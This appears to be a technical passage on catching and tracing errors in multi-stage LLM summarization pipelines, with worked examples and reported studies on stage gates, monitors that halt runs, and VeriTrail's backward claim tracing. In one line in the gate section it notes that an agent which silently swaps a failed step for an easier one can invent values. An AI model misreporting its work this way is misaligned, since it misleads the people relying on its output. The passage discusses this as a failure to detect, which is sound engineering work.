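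One explanation is that source-based measures favor text copied from the source. *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021) reports that earlier systems whose summaries reused more of the source's words scored higher on every faithfulness measure examined. The higher scores might reflect greater accuracy or only more copying. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (2022) compared two trained measures with density, the average length of the passages that a summary copies. Both measures correlated significantly more strongly with density than human ratings did. Density alone matched human judgments about as well as one of the measures and better than the other.

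Copied text partly deserves its high score because the source usually supports a copied sentence, but copying can still mislead. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) lists the ways this happens, such as a pronoun that has lost the noun it referred to or a sentence separated from the one that qualified it. Suppose chunk 7 reads "The board considered the repair. It then turned to a proposal to close the bridge. It rejected the proposal." A summary that copies only the first and last sentences wrongly implies that the board rejected the repair.

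Ou and Lapata checked the claims in summaries of one novel by hand. With extracted sentences as support, 72.7 percent of the claims were correct, compared with 59.1 percent for plain merging and 48.8 percent for extracted sentences alone. This agrees with PRISMA's ranking, but one book is weak evidence. PRISMA also has a weakness, because it gives no credit for true facts that the expert left out.

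Re-grounding makes copying easier, so any test of it needs a measure that copying alone cannot raise, such as coverage of a list of required facts. Reporting density for both versions also helps. If the re-grounded version gains on support but not on coverage, and its density has doubled, the gain may come mostly from copying.

### The same test on the inquiry report

Only the merging calls lack the source, so the developer can generate S1 to S15 once and reuse them throughout the test while varying what the merging calls receive.

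| Version | M1 to M3 receive | The final call receives |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Five summaries each | M1 to M3 |
| Second level re-grounded | Five summaries and their five chunks | M1 to M3 |
| Final call re-grounded | Five summaries each | M1 to M3 and the report |
| Full | Five summaries and their five chunks | M1 to M3 and the report |

The versions can share calls. Two of them use the same re-grounded M1 to M3, and the other two use the same strict ones. Together, the four versions need 15 calls for the chunk summaries, 6 for the second level and 4 for the final summaries, a total of 25 instead of 76. Sharing also reduces chance differences between the final summaries, because they are built from the same intermediate texts wherever possible.

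Every version should use the same instructions, including a sentence such as "If a source passage contradicts a summary, follow the passage." Without that sentence, a merging call that receives both "deferred" and "rejected" has no instruction for choosing between them. The sentence has no effect in the strict version. It is also easy to add a single call on the whole report and a placebo that replaces the words of the chunks with blanks.

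A checker who does not know which version produced each summary then scores each one for support and for coverage of a list of facts drawn up from the report in advance. Suppose coverage is 60 percent in the strict version, 74 with the second level re-grounded, 66 with only the final call re-grounded and 76 in the full version. The whole-pipeline loss is then 16 points, and the stage losses are 14 points at the second level and 6 at the final call. The stage losses add up to more than 16 because some facts, such as the dissent, could be recovered at either stage. With these invented results, re-grounding the second level alone would be enough.

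One report is not enough evidence. Even with 200 problems, a typical measurement by Bu and colleagues was uncertain by about 5.5 points in either direction, so the developer needs a set of similar reports and should compare the versions on each one.

A difference near zero can mean either that the summaries kept everything that matters or that the merging calls did not use the chunks. Reading M2 is usually enough to tell which. If the board still rejects the repair in M2, even though chunk 7 was in the call's input, the call did not use the source.

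### How losses compound

Suppose the inquiry report contains 50 facts that belong in the final summary, and each of the three levels keeps 80 percent of those it receives. The chunk summaries then contain 40 of them, the second-level summaries 32 and the final summary about 26:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

About 51 percent remain, although a checker who measured any one level would have found a respectable 80.

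The calculation assumes that every fact has the same chance of surviving each level, whatever happened to it before, which is doubtful. The inquiry's main finding probably appears in several chunks and is hard to lose, while a dissent mentioned once is at risk in every call. If the same 20 percent of facts were vulnerable at each level, they would all disappear at the first level and 80 percent would reach the end. If each level dropped a different 20 percent of the original 50 facts, only 40 percent would reach the end.

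The measured rate of loss also varies between rounds. *Facts as First Class Objects* reports a test with 20 project constraints, such as a ban on a particular database, in a long simulated conversation. After one round of summarizing, 91 percent of the constraints remained, then 62 percent after two rounds and 46 percent after three. The rounds therefore kept 91, 68 and 74 percent of the constraints they received. Applying the first round's rate to all three would have predicted that 75 percent remained.

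*What to Keep, What to Forget* predicts that errors grow faster than linearly with the number of summaries, because a stored mistake also influences what the next summary draws on. It predicts no such growth in systems that keep the original text and can look it up.

Information theory gives a limit that needs no assumption about rates. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) states it for a text X, a summary Z made only from X, and the answer A to some later question:

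I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X)

I stands for mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. The summary can reveal at most as much about the answer as the text did. *ConCise* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a summary that a model repeatedly rewrites. If the source of an early fact does not reappear, each rewrite can preserve or reduce the summary's information about that fact, but cannot restore what was lost. *MaxIM* (2026) likewise describes an omitted detail as permanently lost unless the model observes it again. Re-grounding provides that second observation.

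### When the source does not fit

Even when a pipeline has stages because the source is too long for one call, some later calls may still be able to receive part of the source. For the inquiry report, each second-level call would receive five summaries and five chunks, about 48,000 tokens, which many models accept. The final call would need about 125,000 tokens, and a model that can take that much could also summarize the report in a single call.

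For large collections and models with small windows, the objection is sound. In Akay and colleagues' system, a final call works from one set of findings per document. It scored 58.1 out of 100 on questions about collections of 200,000 to 250,000 tokens, while a single call with all the documents scored 68.0 and cost more than two and a half times as much. The gap doesn't isolate the effect of losing sight of the source, because a cheaper model wrote the findings. It was smallest, 42.2 against 42.7, on questions that compare a few figures across documents, and much larger, 44.1 against 60.9, on those that require a chain of reasoning. Those two groups had only 15 and 11 questions, but the pattern resembles the one in mathematics, where quantities were preserved but the relationships between them were lost.

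The usual compromise is to give the stage selected passages from the source. In Ou and Lapata's design, these passages roughly double the input of a merge, to about 16,000 tokens for M2. They produced modest gains on the measures used, even though they were a small part of the source. In mathematics, showing half of a problem did not help, but this is weaker evidence against selected passages than it may seem, because blanking out words removes information that a well-chosen passage would keep.

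A pipeline could also pass along the most important facts without rewriting them. *ConCise* describes a system that appends each round's conclusions to a list and never compresses them again, so the list grows every round. In the inquiry pipeline, ordinary code could copy the line on dissents from each chunk summary into the final call's prompt. This would prevent the merging calls from losing a dissent that a chunk summary had recorded, but it would not recover the one that the summary of chunk 3 left out.

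The developer can also run the test on a source short enough to fit in every call. A 40,000-token report cut into chunks of about 2,700 tokens has the same 15 chunks and three levels as the full-sized one. The result will not transfer exactly, because shorter chunks are easier to summarize, but it shows which level loses the most, and so where adding a few source passages is most likely to help.

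## Placing checks between stages and acting on failures

Noticing that S7 contains "rejected" helps only if a program or a person acts on it before the merging call uses S7. A gate is a check at an interface that can stop, correct or flag a text before the next stage uses it. It can use the support and coverage checks already described, and it adds a rule for acting on their results.

### A gate step by step

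A gate between the chunk summaries and the merging calls could handle the summary of chunk 7 as follows:

1. The program collects S7, its input C7, the specification for chunk summaries and the settings of the call.
2. Ordinary code checks that S7 ended normally, has at most 1,600 tokens and includes its line on dissents. It also looks up every name, date and number from S7 in C7.
3. If S7 passes, a judge compares its claims with C7 and looks for the required facts from C7 in S7.
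4. A rule written in code chooses an action.
5. The program records the verdicts, the action and the exact text it passes on.

*VReAct* (2026), a design for agents with built-in checks, also runs cheap tests first, so the developer pays for a judge only where code cannot decide. It sets the limit on retries in ordinary code and reports failed steps as failures. An agent that replaces a failed step with an easier one without reporting the change can invent values.

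| Action | What happens to S7 | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The merging call receives it unchanged | Any error the gate missed goes with it |
| Retry | The model summarizes chunk 7 again | The new draft repeats the error or adds another |
| Correct | Code or a model changes "rejected" to "deferred" | The correction is wrong |
| Remove | The program deletes the sentence about the repair | M2 no longer mentions the repair |
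| Flag | The merging call receives S7 with a warning | The model ignores the warning |
| Send to a person | Someone compares the sentence with chunk 7 | The run waits, and people tire of false alarms |
| Stop | The pipeline ends with a failure report | One false alarm costs the whole run |

The right action depends on the failure. If the summary omits a dissent, removing text won't help, so the pipeline needs to retry or insert the dissent from the chunk. If the checker has already found the sentence that records the deferral, correcting one word is safer than redrafting the whole summary.

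Retries work best on random errors. Suppose instead that the wording of chunk 7 leads the model to wrongly write "rejected" in every draft, and the gate has an independent 75 percent chance of catching the error in each draft. With three attempts, the chance that a wrong draft passes is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58 percent, compared with 25 percent for one attempt. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that more samples reduce random variation but can leave a shared systematic error unchanged. After one or two failures, the program should therefore try something different, such as giving the model the evidence sentence or asking a person.

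Errors often go unrepaired even when a check catches them immediately. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) used algebra software to check each equation as a model wrote its solution, which took about 25 milliseconds per equation. If an equation failed, the program discarded anything after it, added a note that the line was wrong and let the model continue. On 2,700 problems, this raised the accuracy of three open models by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points. Depending on the model, the software found a failed equation in 22 to 72 percent of the answers that were wrong without intervention, and the intervention corrected 21 to 51 percent of those answers. In Rahman's experiment, where no stage had access to the missing evidence, the recovery rate was zero.

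### Inserted errors in a financial chain

Singh and Pawar tested gates on their chain of Researcher, Analyst, Writer and Reviewer, using 140 questions about company filings from the FinanceBench benchmark. For each question, a program changed two or three of the figures the Researcher had extracted before the Analyst received them, altering 346 figures in total. It changed amounts by 15 to 40 percent and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

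They first measured how many of these errors a checker could find at each stage if nobody intervened. One checker was GPT-4o, acting as a judge without access to the filings, and the other was a program that compared numbers with reference values.

| Text checked | GPT-4o judge | Number matcher | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
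| Writer's narrative | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's final text | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Singh and Pawar explain the decline with an example. The Researcher's text gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The Analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3 percent increase, and the Writer attributes the increase to supply chain problems. The Reviewer, which does not have the filing, approves the analysis. A checker would have to work back through the explanation and the calculation to find the error in the final text.

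Part of the decline may occur simply because later agents leave figures out, and a checker cannot find a wrong figure that is no longer there. In a separate run with another model and no checks, almost 40 percent of the inserted values were missing from the final report.

A judge without the source can only assess whether a figure is plausible. Five models tested on the Researcher's text found between 51.4 and 87.0 percent of the errors. The four models with results reported by error type found a larger share of the altered percentages than of the altered dollar amounts. In the inquiry pipeline, "rejected" is as plausible as "deferred", so a judge without chunk 7 would have little basis for telling which is correct.

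Singh and Pawar then compared three versions of the chain, with Gemini 2.5 Flash in every role. One had no checks, one ran the number matcher on the final report, and one ran it after each of the first three agents and added corrections for the next agent.

| Result | No check | End check | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of inserted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
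| Correction rate | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates caught 266 of the 346 errors. In 87 of those cases, the wrong value disappeared but the next agent did not carry the correct one forward, which left a gap in the report. Singh and Pawar attribute the lower quality score to these gaps and suggest putting the correct value directly into the next agent's input. The score measured only internal consistency, so a fluent report with a wrong figure could score higher than an accurate one with a gap.

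The drop in quality may also be partly chance. The gated reports scored 0.23 points lower than those with no check, but the reports with an end check scored 0.28 points higher than those with no check, even though the end check could not change the report.

### Placement or permission to correct

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of checks matters more than whether a pipeline checks its texts at all, and they describe placement as the only difference between the end check and the gates. But the gates could also correct errors, while the end check could only report them. The end check therefore cannot have caused the small difference between 60.7 and 58.4 percent survival. The experiment shows that correcting errors during a run works much better than leaving them in the report, but not how well an end check would work if it could send the report back for correction.

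A check at the end might work quite well. In the first experiment, the number matcher still found 67.1 percent of the errors in the Reviewer's text. If an end check found two thirds of the surviving errors and the Writer then fixed every error it found, survival would fall from 60.7 to about 20 percent, close to the 16.2 percent with gates. Judging by the 87 gaps, the Writer probably would not fix them all. Everything that depends on a wrong figure also has to be corrected. If the cost of goods sold changes, so does the growth rate, and the explanation about supply chains may no longer make sense.

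The experiment also favored the first gate, because the program inserted every error just before it. In a real chain, the Analyst can make an arithmetic mistake or the Writer can attribute a figure to the wrong year, and a check on the Researcher's text can't find either error.

### Why the later gates added so little

Singh and Pawar predict survival by multiplying the share of errors that escapes each gate:

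P(survival) = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

This implies that the gates together catch 89.4 percent of the errors, but they actually caught 76.9 percent. The multiplication assumes that an error missed by Gate 1 is as likely as any other error to be caught later. Gate 1 caught 261 errors and missed 85. If the misses had been independent, Gates 2 and 3 would have caught about 48 of those 85, but they caught only 5.

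The gates probably missed the same errors because they used the same method. If a matcher cannot recognize a figure because of its units, running it again on the next text is unlikely to help. The correct calculation uses the chance of a miss given the earlier misses:

P(missed by all) = P(missed by 1) × P(missed by 2 and 3, given missed by 1) = 85/346 × 80/85 ≈ 0.231

All three gates missed 80 errors, but only 56 errors remained in the final report, so at least 24 disappeared without any gate catching them. The formula's 10.6 percent is fairly close to the measured 16.2 percent partly because the formula overestimates how many errors the gates catch and doesn't account for the figures that later agents drop, and these two mistakes offset each other.

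The 89.3 percent escape rate for Gate 3 is also misleading, because most of the inserted values had already disappeared by the time the gate ran, and the rate counts them as escapes. Singh and Pawar take this rate as evidence that errors become almost impossible to recover once they are part of a narrative.

| Gate | Errors caught, share of all 346 | Inserted values still in the text | Caught, share of those still present |
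|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 1, after the Researcher | 75.4% | 96.8% | 78% |
| Gate 2, after the Analyst | 51.7% | 70.2% | 74% |
| Gate 3, after the Writer | 10.7% | 24.6% | 43% |

The last column is the first percentage divided by the second, which assumes that a gate can only catch a value that is still in the text. By this estimate, detection gets worse in the narrative, but by much less than the 89.3 percent escape rate suggests.

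The table also raises doubts about the advice to put most of the budget into Gate 1. That gate caught 75.4 percent of the errors, yet 70.2 percent of the inserted values were still in the Analyst's text. The share fell to 24.6 percent only in the Writer's text, after a second gate had added its corrections. The Analyst may have failed to apply many of the first corrections, or it may have repeated the wrong values while explaining them. The study did not include a version with Gate 1 alone, which would have helped to settle this.

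### What the gates compared the figures with

In the detection experiment, the number matcher used three references: the benchmark's expert answers, the evidence passages behind them, and the Researcher's output from before the program changed it. Singh and Pawar describe the gates as the same kind of matcher with a tolerance of 2 percent. If the gates also used these references, they relied on information that would be unavailable in a real deployment. When the Researcher itself makes a mistake, there is no earlier, correct copy of its output and no expert answer to the user's question.

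A real deployment does have the filing, but a filing is harder to check against. It contains many numbers, and a matcher that accepts any figure found in it would accept last year's cost in place of this year's. The matcher would also reject a correct growth rate that the filing never states, unless the code recalculates the rate. Only one of the 266 interventions rejected a correct value, and a gate that had to search whole filings would probably miss more errors and reject more correct values. The table format suggested earlier for company filings would help because each row gives the item, period and page, so the gate could compare the value with that page alone.

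### CHARM, a monitor that can halt the run

Mishra (2026), in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, describes a system called CHARM for pipelines that search for documents and reason over them in five stages. Three monitors give each stage's output a score between 0 and 1. The first uses an entailment model to compare the output with the documents retrieved at the start. The second looks for shifts in meaning between stages, and the third for unexplained rises in the model's confidence. The program halts the pipeline if the weighted sum is high enough:

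0.4 × evidence + 0.4 × shift + 0.2 × confidence ≥ 0.55

Under this rule, no single monitor can halt the pipeline. If S7 replaced "deferred" with "rejected", the evidence monitor might give the contradiction the maximum score of 1. But the summary's overall meaning would hardly change, and with scores of 0.1 for shift and 0 for confidence, the sum would be 0.44. A gate for the inquiry pipeline needs a rule that triggers an action when there is one clear contradiction of a required fact.

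After halting, CHARM chooses one of four responses.

| Response | Caught errors resolved | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Search again with a changed query | 88.4% | 320 milliseconds |
| Verify a stage's output if confidence is low | 74.1% | 38 milliseconds per stage |
| Ask an independent verifier | 95.2% | Twice the computation |
| Return to the last sound stage and rerun | 91.7% | 1.8 times the computation of the run |

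The independent verifier is a different model with its own reference collection. It receives only the original question and the disputed claim, so the pipeline's intermediate texts cannot mislead it. This design addresses the weakness of the three financial gates, which missed the same errors because they shared a method.

CHARM flagged 89.4 percent of inserted errors within one stage of their insertion, and it flagged 5.3 percent of runs without inserted errors. SelfCheckGPT, which examined only the final output, found 24.3 percent of the inserted errors, but the two detectors differ in method as well as placement. SelfCheckGPT samples several outputs and tests whether they agree, while CHARM compares texts with retrieved evidence. The inserted errors were also synthetic. Among 50 runs that had gone wrong without any insertion, CHARM flagged 38. In the other 12, the error arose in the final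 stage, after the point where the monitors could catch it.

### VERIMAP, which writes its own criteria

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VERIMAP, a system in which a strong model, the planner, divides a task into subtasks and writes the pass criteria for each one, either as Python tests or as instructions for a model. A cheaper model does the subtasks. If its output fails any check, it tries again with an explanation of the failure. After three failed attempts, the planner writes a new plan, and after five failed plans, the system returns a failure report.

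The study included a version of the system that continued after failed checks without retrying or replanning. Comparing it with the full system separates the effect of acting on failures from the effect of the plans and checks. The financial experiment did not include this comparison.

| Version | News questions | Hard programming tasks | School mathematics | Olympiad mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
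| Plan without checks | 67.0% | 28.4% | 57.2% | 21.4% |
| Plan with a general model checker | 77.6% | 28.4% | 87.0% | 29.0% |
| VERIMAP, no action after a failure | 75.4% | 31.1% | 89.2% | 32.0% |
| VERIMAP, full system | 78.2% | 40.5% | 93.6% | 41.2% |
| One GPT-4.1 agent, no plan | 68.4% | 36.5% | 91.8% | 40.8% |

Acting on failures added between 2.8 and 9.5 points on these tasks. Much of the remaining advantage over plans without checks must come from something else, because VERIMAP was far ahead in school mathematics even when it did nothing about a failed check. VERIMAP also makes its agents exchange data in fixed formats with named fields, which may explain part of the remaining advantage. On the olympiad problems, the full system was only 0.4 points better than a single agent using the planner's model.

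The checkers' mistakes depended on the task. On the hard programming tasks, the general checker never rejected a correct program, but it passed a wrong one in 71.6 percent of cases. Its accuracy was 28.4 percent, so it apparently passed every wrong program. VERIMAP's checks passed a wrong program in 23.0 percent of cases and rejected a correct one in 21.6 percent. On the olympiad problems, VERIMAP's checks still passed a wrong answer in 55.4 percent of cases.

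The news questions are the closest to summarization, and VERIMAP relied almost entirely on natural-language checks for them. With GPT-4.1 as the planner, it was barely better than the general checker, and with two other planners it was clearly worse. With Claude Sonnet 4, it scored 64.6 percent, compared with 79.0 for the general checker and 74.2 with no checks. Model-written criteria are therefore most promising where code can test them, and a developer should compare them with a simple check before using them on summaries.

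### How false alarms add up

A false alarm rate that sounds low for one text can be high for a whole run. If a gate wrongly rejects a share f of correct texts, and its mistakes on different texts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among n correct texts is:

P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

At a false alarm rate of 5 percent per text, a pipeline that checked the inquiry's 18 intermediate outputs and stopped at every alarm would abandon 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60 percent, of its flawless runs. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent for the whole run, the rate per text would have to be below 0.3 percent. CHARM's 5.3 percent is a rate for whole runs, so it is much stricter than 5 percent per text.

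The same calculation applies within a summary. If a gate rejects a summary when any of its 10 claims fails, a false alarm rate of 0.5 percent per claim becomes about 5 percent for the summary. Adding criteria can therefore make a gate worse even if each criterion is fairly accurate.

When errors are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose 5 percent of the 18 texts contain a serious error and the gate catches 75 percent of those. On average, a run then produces about 0.7 correct alarms and 0.9 false ones. A person can easily check this many flagged sentences against the source, but removing them automatically would delete more true statements than false ones. Retrying takes only one call per alarm, but after a false alarm it replaces a correct draft with one that may be worse.

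A second checker can confirm the first checker's alarms before the program does anything drastic. It should use a different method. It examines only the flagged texts, so it can be expensive to run. It will dismiss some real errors, and it cannot find errors the first checker missed.

### Where to spend a limited budget

The benefit of a gate depends on how many errors it catches that no other check would, how many of those the pipeline then repairs, how likely each one was to reach the reader, and how much harm it would have done. The developer has to weigh this benefit against the time and money spent on checking and the harm done by false alarms. Tests in ordinary code take almost no time or money to run and belong at every interface, as long as their false alarm rate is low. It is harder to decide where to use a judge that compares texts with the source.

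In the inquiry pipeline, checking every text at any one level against the source means reading the whole report once. The choice of level affects how much summary text there is to check and how many calls it takes to repair an error that began in S7. The table assumes a final summary of 1,000 tokens.

| Level checked | Source tokens | Summary tokens to check | Calls to rerun after an error in S7 |
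|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk summaries | 120,000 | 24,000 | 1 |
| Second-level summaries | 120,000 | 4,800 | 2 |
| Final summary | 120,000 | 1,000 | 3 |

Early gates have to check a lot of text that never reaches the reader. Suppose the 15 chunk summaries contain 30 unsupported claims, and one claim in 24 survives to the final summary, matching the reduction in length. About 1.25 of these errors then reach the final summary. If merging adds another 0.75, the final summary contains 2 errors on average. A gate that catches and repairs 75 percent of the errors in the chunk summaries would make more than 22 repairs and leave about 1.06 errors in the final summary. An end check that catches and repairs the same share would make 1.5 repairs and leave 0.5 errors. If the end check caught less than about 47 percent of the errors, it would leave more than the early gate does.

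These invented numbers cover only unsupported claims. Omissions are harder to fix later because each successive summary has less room for the missing facts. A gate on the chunk summaries can check for a short list of items, namely decisions, recommendations and dissents, and insert any that are missing before the merging calls run. For this pipeline, a reasonable plan is to check all 18 intermediate outputs with code, use a judge to check that the chunk summaries contain the required facts, and check every claim in the final summary, returning it for correction if needed. If the merging calls also receive the original chunks, some of the early checking may be unnecessary.

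An early gate is more valuable when one error causes several others, as in the financial chain, or when many outputs reuse the same text. GraphRAG reuses descriptions in this way, so it makes sense to correct a description before the program stores it. An early gate is necessary when no later checker will have access to the source.

In other pipelines, an early gate is the wrong choice. It cannot catch errors that first appear when a later stage combines two accurate texts, such as reversing the order of the deferral and the corrosion report, so it is of little use if most errors arise during merging. If a stage produces ten rough drafts and the next chooses one, checking only the chosen draft takes a tenth of the work. A gate with no reliable reference to check against mainly produces false alarms and unjustified confidence.

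## Tracing a final statement back to the stage that introduced an error

An end check on the inquiry summary can show that the board never rejected the repair, but the developer still has to find which of the 19 calls changed the word. If the program recorded the run, the developer can search backward from the final summary until the error disappears. Metropolitansky and Larson call this error localization. The developer can search backward from a correct claim in the same way to establish its provenance.

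Metropolitansky and Larson presented VeriTrail, their program for both purposes, at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. It works from the final output toward the source because texts usually get longer in that direction. When it rules out a text near the end, it can skip the longer texts that fed into it.

### The algorithm

VeriTrail needs the graph of a run, the claims in the final output and a number q, which sets how many verdicts of "not fully supported" in a row end the search. It traces each claim separately, in these steps:

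1. A model splits the claim into sub-claims and keeps splitting until it finds no further parts or has made 20 attempts. VeriTrail gives no verdicts on sub-claims. It uses them to remind the model that evidence about any part of the claim matters.
2. The program collects the texts that the final call received and numbers their sentences. A model reads up to 40 sentences at a time and returns the numbers of those that strongly imply that the claim or a sub-claim is true or false. It also writes a short summary of this evidence.
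3. If the model found no evidence, the verdict is "not fully supported". Otherwise, a model chooses between "fully supported", "not fully supported" and "inconclusive". For this it reads source pieces in full, but only the evidence summary for intermediate outputs. A sentence such as "He served as its CEO" would be unclear on its own.
4. The program chooses the next texts. After "fully supported" or "inconclusive", it moves to the inputs of the texts that contained evidence. After "not fully supported", it moves to the inputs of every text it has just checked, in case the model overlooked something. It skips texts it has already checked but keeps any source pieces with evidence for later verdicts.
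5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until it reaches q consecutive verdicts of "not fully supported" or has no new texts to check.

If the final verdict is "not fully supported", VeriTrail finds the last round in which the claim was "fully supported". The intermediate outputs that supplied the evidence in that round support the claim, but their own inputs do not, so the stage that produced those outputs is the error stage. If the first q verdicts were all "not fully supported", the error stage is the final stage. If some verdicts were inconclusive and none was "fully supported", VeriTrail does not identify an error stage.

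### Tracing the rejected repair

In the inquiry graph, the chunks are stage 1, the chunk summaries stage 2, the second-level summaries stage 3 and the final summary stage 4. With q set to 1, the search for "The board rejected the repair" takes three rounds. The sentence numbers are invented.

| Round | Texts checked | Evidence found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M1 to M3 | M2.14: the board rejected the repair | Fully supported |
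| 2 | S6 to S10 | S7.22: the board rejected the repair | Fully supported |
| 3 | C7 | C7.131: the board deferred the repair | Not fully supported |

After round 1, the program moves only to the inputs of M2, because M1 and M3 contained no evidence. After round 2, it moves only to C7, and the verdict in round 3 ends the search. The claim last had full support in round 2, from S7, so the error stage is stage 2, the chunk summaries. A higher q would give the same answer, because C7 has no inputs left to check.

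The search covered 9 texts totaling about 20,800 tokens, compared with 120,000 in the whole report. It also found the exact sentence, S7.22, which is more useful to the developer than the name of the stage.

If S7 had correctly used "deferred", the claim would have failed in round 2, and the error would have started in the second-level summaries. If M2 had also been correct, the claim would have failed in round 1, and the error would have started in the final call.

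A trace can also be useful when a claim passes. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, a GraphRAG answer states that legislative efforts have addressed the high cost of diabetes-related supplies in the US. VeriTrail finds the claim fully supported in all four rounds. The last piece of evidence is a quotation about a North Carolina bill to cap the price of insulin. A reader who sees only the verdict may assume the legislation is national, but the trail shows that the evidence concerns one state and one drug.

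### Two datasets with complete runs

Metropolitansky and Larson found no dataset of complete runs with human verdicts on the final claims, so they built two to test VeriTrail.

FABLES+ contains the regenerated summaries mentioned earlier, which cover 22 books, and their 734 claims. Its labels come partly from the readers in FABLES, a 2024 dataset by Kim and others, and partly from Metropolitansky and Larson. The source did not fully support 14 percent of the claims.

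DiverseSumm+ uses the GraphRAG run described earlier, on 1,479 news articles from DiverseSumm, a collection of news stories with about ten articles each. GraphRAG's 20 answers contained 560 claims. Four hired annotators judged each claim against the articles on its story, and one of the researchers judged it with access to all the articles. The final label was the majority's for 81 percent of the claims and the researcher's for the rest. The articles did not fully support 26 percent of the claims.

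The annotators often disagreed. Their agreement on DiverseSumm+ was 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.68 for claims that nobody expressed doubt about and 0.38 for the others. Some of a checker's apparent mistakes on this dataset may therefore be reasonable readings of ambiguous claims. Another weakness is that the researchers helped with the labeling while also testing their own method.

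### How well VeriTrail detects errors

Metropolitansky and Larson report balanced accuracy and macro F1. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, so it falls when a checker raises many false alarms. A checker that accepted every claim would be correct for 86 percent of the book claims, but it would not score well on either measure.

| Checker | Books, macro F1 | Books, balanced accuracy | News, macro F1 | News, balanced accuracy |
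|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, q = 1 | 74.0 | 84.6 | 76.6 | 83.0 |
| VeriTrail, q = 3 | 84.5 | 83.6 | 79.5 | 76.3 |
| Retrieved passages and GPT-4o | 69.6 | 76.5 | 75.1 | 74.0 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 62.2 | 69.0 | 72.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, long input | 61.1 | 60.8 | 49.8 | 57.6 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, long input | 60.7 | 58.2 | 62.9 | 61.5 |
| AlignScore | 59.6 | 67.5 | 60.4 | 62.7 |
| INFUSE | 40.5 | 59.5 | 20.0 | 50.1 |

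The long-input checkers received the whole book or all the articles in one prompt, though GPT-4.1 Mini could fit only about 80 percent of the articles. Their poor results suggest that fitting a source into the context window is not enough for reliable checking, at least with these models. The retrieval method, which gave GPT-4o the 15 passages most similar to each claim, came closest to VeriTrail. On the news claims, its balanced accuracy was 2.3 points below that of VeriTrail with q = 3.

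These VeriTrail results are from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is now more than two years old. VeriTrail also outperformed the retrieval method on both macro F1 and balanced accuracy with DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only on balanced accuracy with a 2024 version of Mistral Large. Even older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a June 2023 version of GPT-4, wrote the book summaries being checked. A current model would probably be a better checker, but summaries written by current models may also contain fewer and subtler errors.

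### Stopping early or continuing

The two settings of q make different mistakes. The table converts the published rates into counts for every 100 unsupported claims.

| Setting | Books, errors caught | Books, false alarms | News, errors caught | News, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 | 87 | 110 | 90 | 73 |
| q = 3 | 71 | 23 | 56 | 10 |

With q = 1, VeriTrail is wrong about more than half of the book claims it flags as errors, because overlooking a single sentence is enough to make it reject a claim. With q = 3, it can correct such a mistake in a later round, but each extra round also gives it another chance to accept an unsupported claim. At this setting, it misses 44% of the errors in the news claims.

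Some false alarms point to a real defect. For example, the final summary might correctly say "deferred" although M2 and S7 both say "rejected". With q = 1, VeriTrail stops after round 1 and reports an unsupported claim, which the test would count as a false alarm. With q = 3, it continues to the chunks, finds the deferral in C7 and accepts the claim, even though the final call did not get "deferred" from its inputs.

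### Cost and the share of texts checked

Metropolitansky and Larson also compared the cost of checking one claim.

| Checker | Books | News |
|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail with GPT-4o, q = 3 | $1.20 | $2.12 |
| VeriTrail with GPT-4o, q = 1 | $0.90 | $1.22 |
| VeriTrail with Gemini 2.5 Flash, q = 1 | $0.09 | $0.14 |
| Retrieved passages and GPT-4o | $0.12 | $0.04 |
| Human annotation | $1.65 | $2.41 |

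The human costs are hard to compare with the others. The $2.41 per news claim paid for four people's judgments, or about 60 cents each, which is less than VeriTrail cost with GPT-4o. But the annotators only compared claims with articles and did not trace them through intermediate texts.

A book summary in FABLES+ has 33 claims on average. Tracing them all costs about $40 with GPT-4o and q = 3, or about $3 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and q = 1. A developer can reduce the cost by running a cheaper end check first and tracing only the claims that fail it. A pipeline as small as the inquiry's hardly needs the program, since a person could look up a handful of failed claims in 34 texts.

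Automatic tracing is more valuable for large graphs. With q = 3, VeriTrail checked an average of 47 percent of the texts in a book's graph but only 1 percent of those behind a GraphRAG answer, which is still more than 1,100 texts per claim. With q = 1, the shares were 38 and 0.3 percent.

### How much of the accuracy comes from tracing

VeriTrail differs from the retrieval method in two ways. It traces claims through the intermediate outputs, and it uses a model to choose the evidence instead of ranking passages by their similarity to the claim. To separate the effects of these differences, Metropolitansky and Larson built a hybrid that traces claims but ranks the texts by similarity at every level. They tested it with q = 1 on 415 claims from six books and seven questions. The results in this table use 15 retrieved texts.

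| Method | Traces claims | Model chooses evidence | Books, macro F1 | Books, balanced accuracy | News, macro F1 | News, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail | Yes | Yes | 69.2 | 80.5 | 81.2 | 85.8 |
| Hybrid | Yes | No | 61.5 | 75.4 | 77.7 | 82.8 |
| Retrieval | No | No | 66.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 70.2 |

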